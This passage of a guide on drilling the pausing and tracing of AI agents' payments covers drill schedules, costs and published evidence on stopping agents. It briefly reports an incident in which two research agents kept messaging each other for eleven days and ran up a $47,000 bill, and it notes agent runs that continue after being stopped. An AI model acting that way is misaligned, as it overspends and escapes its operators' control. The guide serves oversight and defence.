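The people who would respond to a real fault, including whoever is on duty at night, should carry out the stop during the drill. Someone who didn't build the system should choose the time, decide what counts as a pass and select the charges to trace. Engineers who know these details in advance can have the right page open when the drill starts or prepare the records for the selected purchases.

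Fennick might pause each lane once a month, trace a sample before closing each month's accounts and run the other drills every three months. With three lanes, that makes 36 pause drills a year. If each takes half an hour of staff time, worth 30 dollars, they cost 1,080 dollars a year, less than the agent spent on repeat orders in one incident.

Some changes call for an immediate drill:

- a new model, agent release or set of tools, because the agent may respond to a refusal differently
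- a new card, key, wallet or payment route
- a change to the spending rules or the server that applies them
- a change in the supplier's software, such as the one that made pausing a Lithic business account stop all its cards
- the departure of someone who could pause or reopen a lane
- a real incident, after the repair and before the lane reopens

Fennick needs to repeat only the pause, limit and tracing drills for a new card, and only the parent drill for a new way of creating sub-agents.

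### How much evidence exists

Very little public evidence shows how well companies can stop agents' payments in live use. Published drills with real money, stated pass marks and measured stop times are hard to find. Most available tests cover only part of the problem or use simulated payments.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) looked for ways to attack x402 payments by sending more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations on local and public test blockchains. It also checked four live services. Its review of those services and three software kits found 11 vulnerabilities. This is useful evidence about x402's security, but it doesn't show how quickly an operator can stop an agent.

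*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reported that no complete public AP2 system was available at the time of its tests, so the researchers built their own. They caution that other companies' systems may not fail in the same ways.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks for running agents and found that none fully guaranteed that a paused, cancelled or timed-out run would have no further effects. Hemingway tested four kinds of stop, but with simulated costs and example code. Leon's test used a live commercial service but measured API requests, not purchases.

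Incident accounts usually come from the people involved or from the press, and few give the time between the order to stop and the last payment. Hemingway relays a case in which two of four research agents kept sending each other messages for eleven days. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. The case shows why alerts should monitor spending as well as whether the software is running, but it doesn't show whether a pause would have worked.

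A buyer can ask a supplier for its unpublished test results: how many stops it tested, on which routes and dates, how often it attempted payments, and the longest delay. If the supplier has none, the buyer should run the drills with a small balance before trusting the system with a large one.
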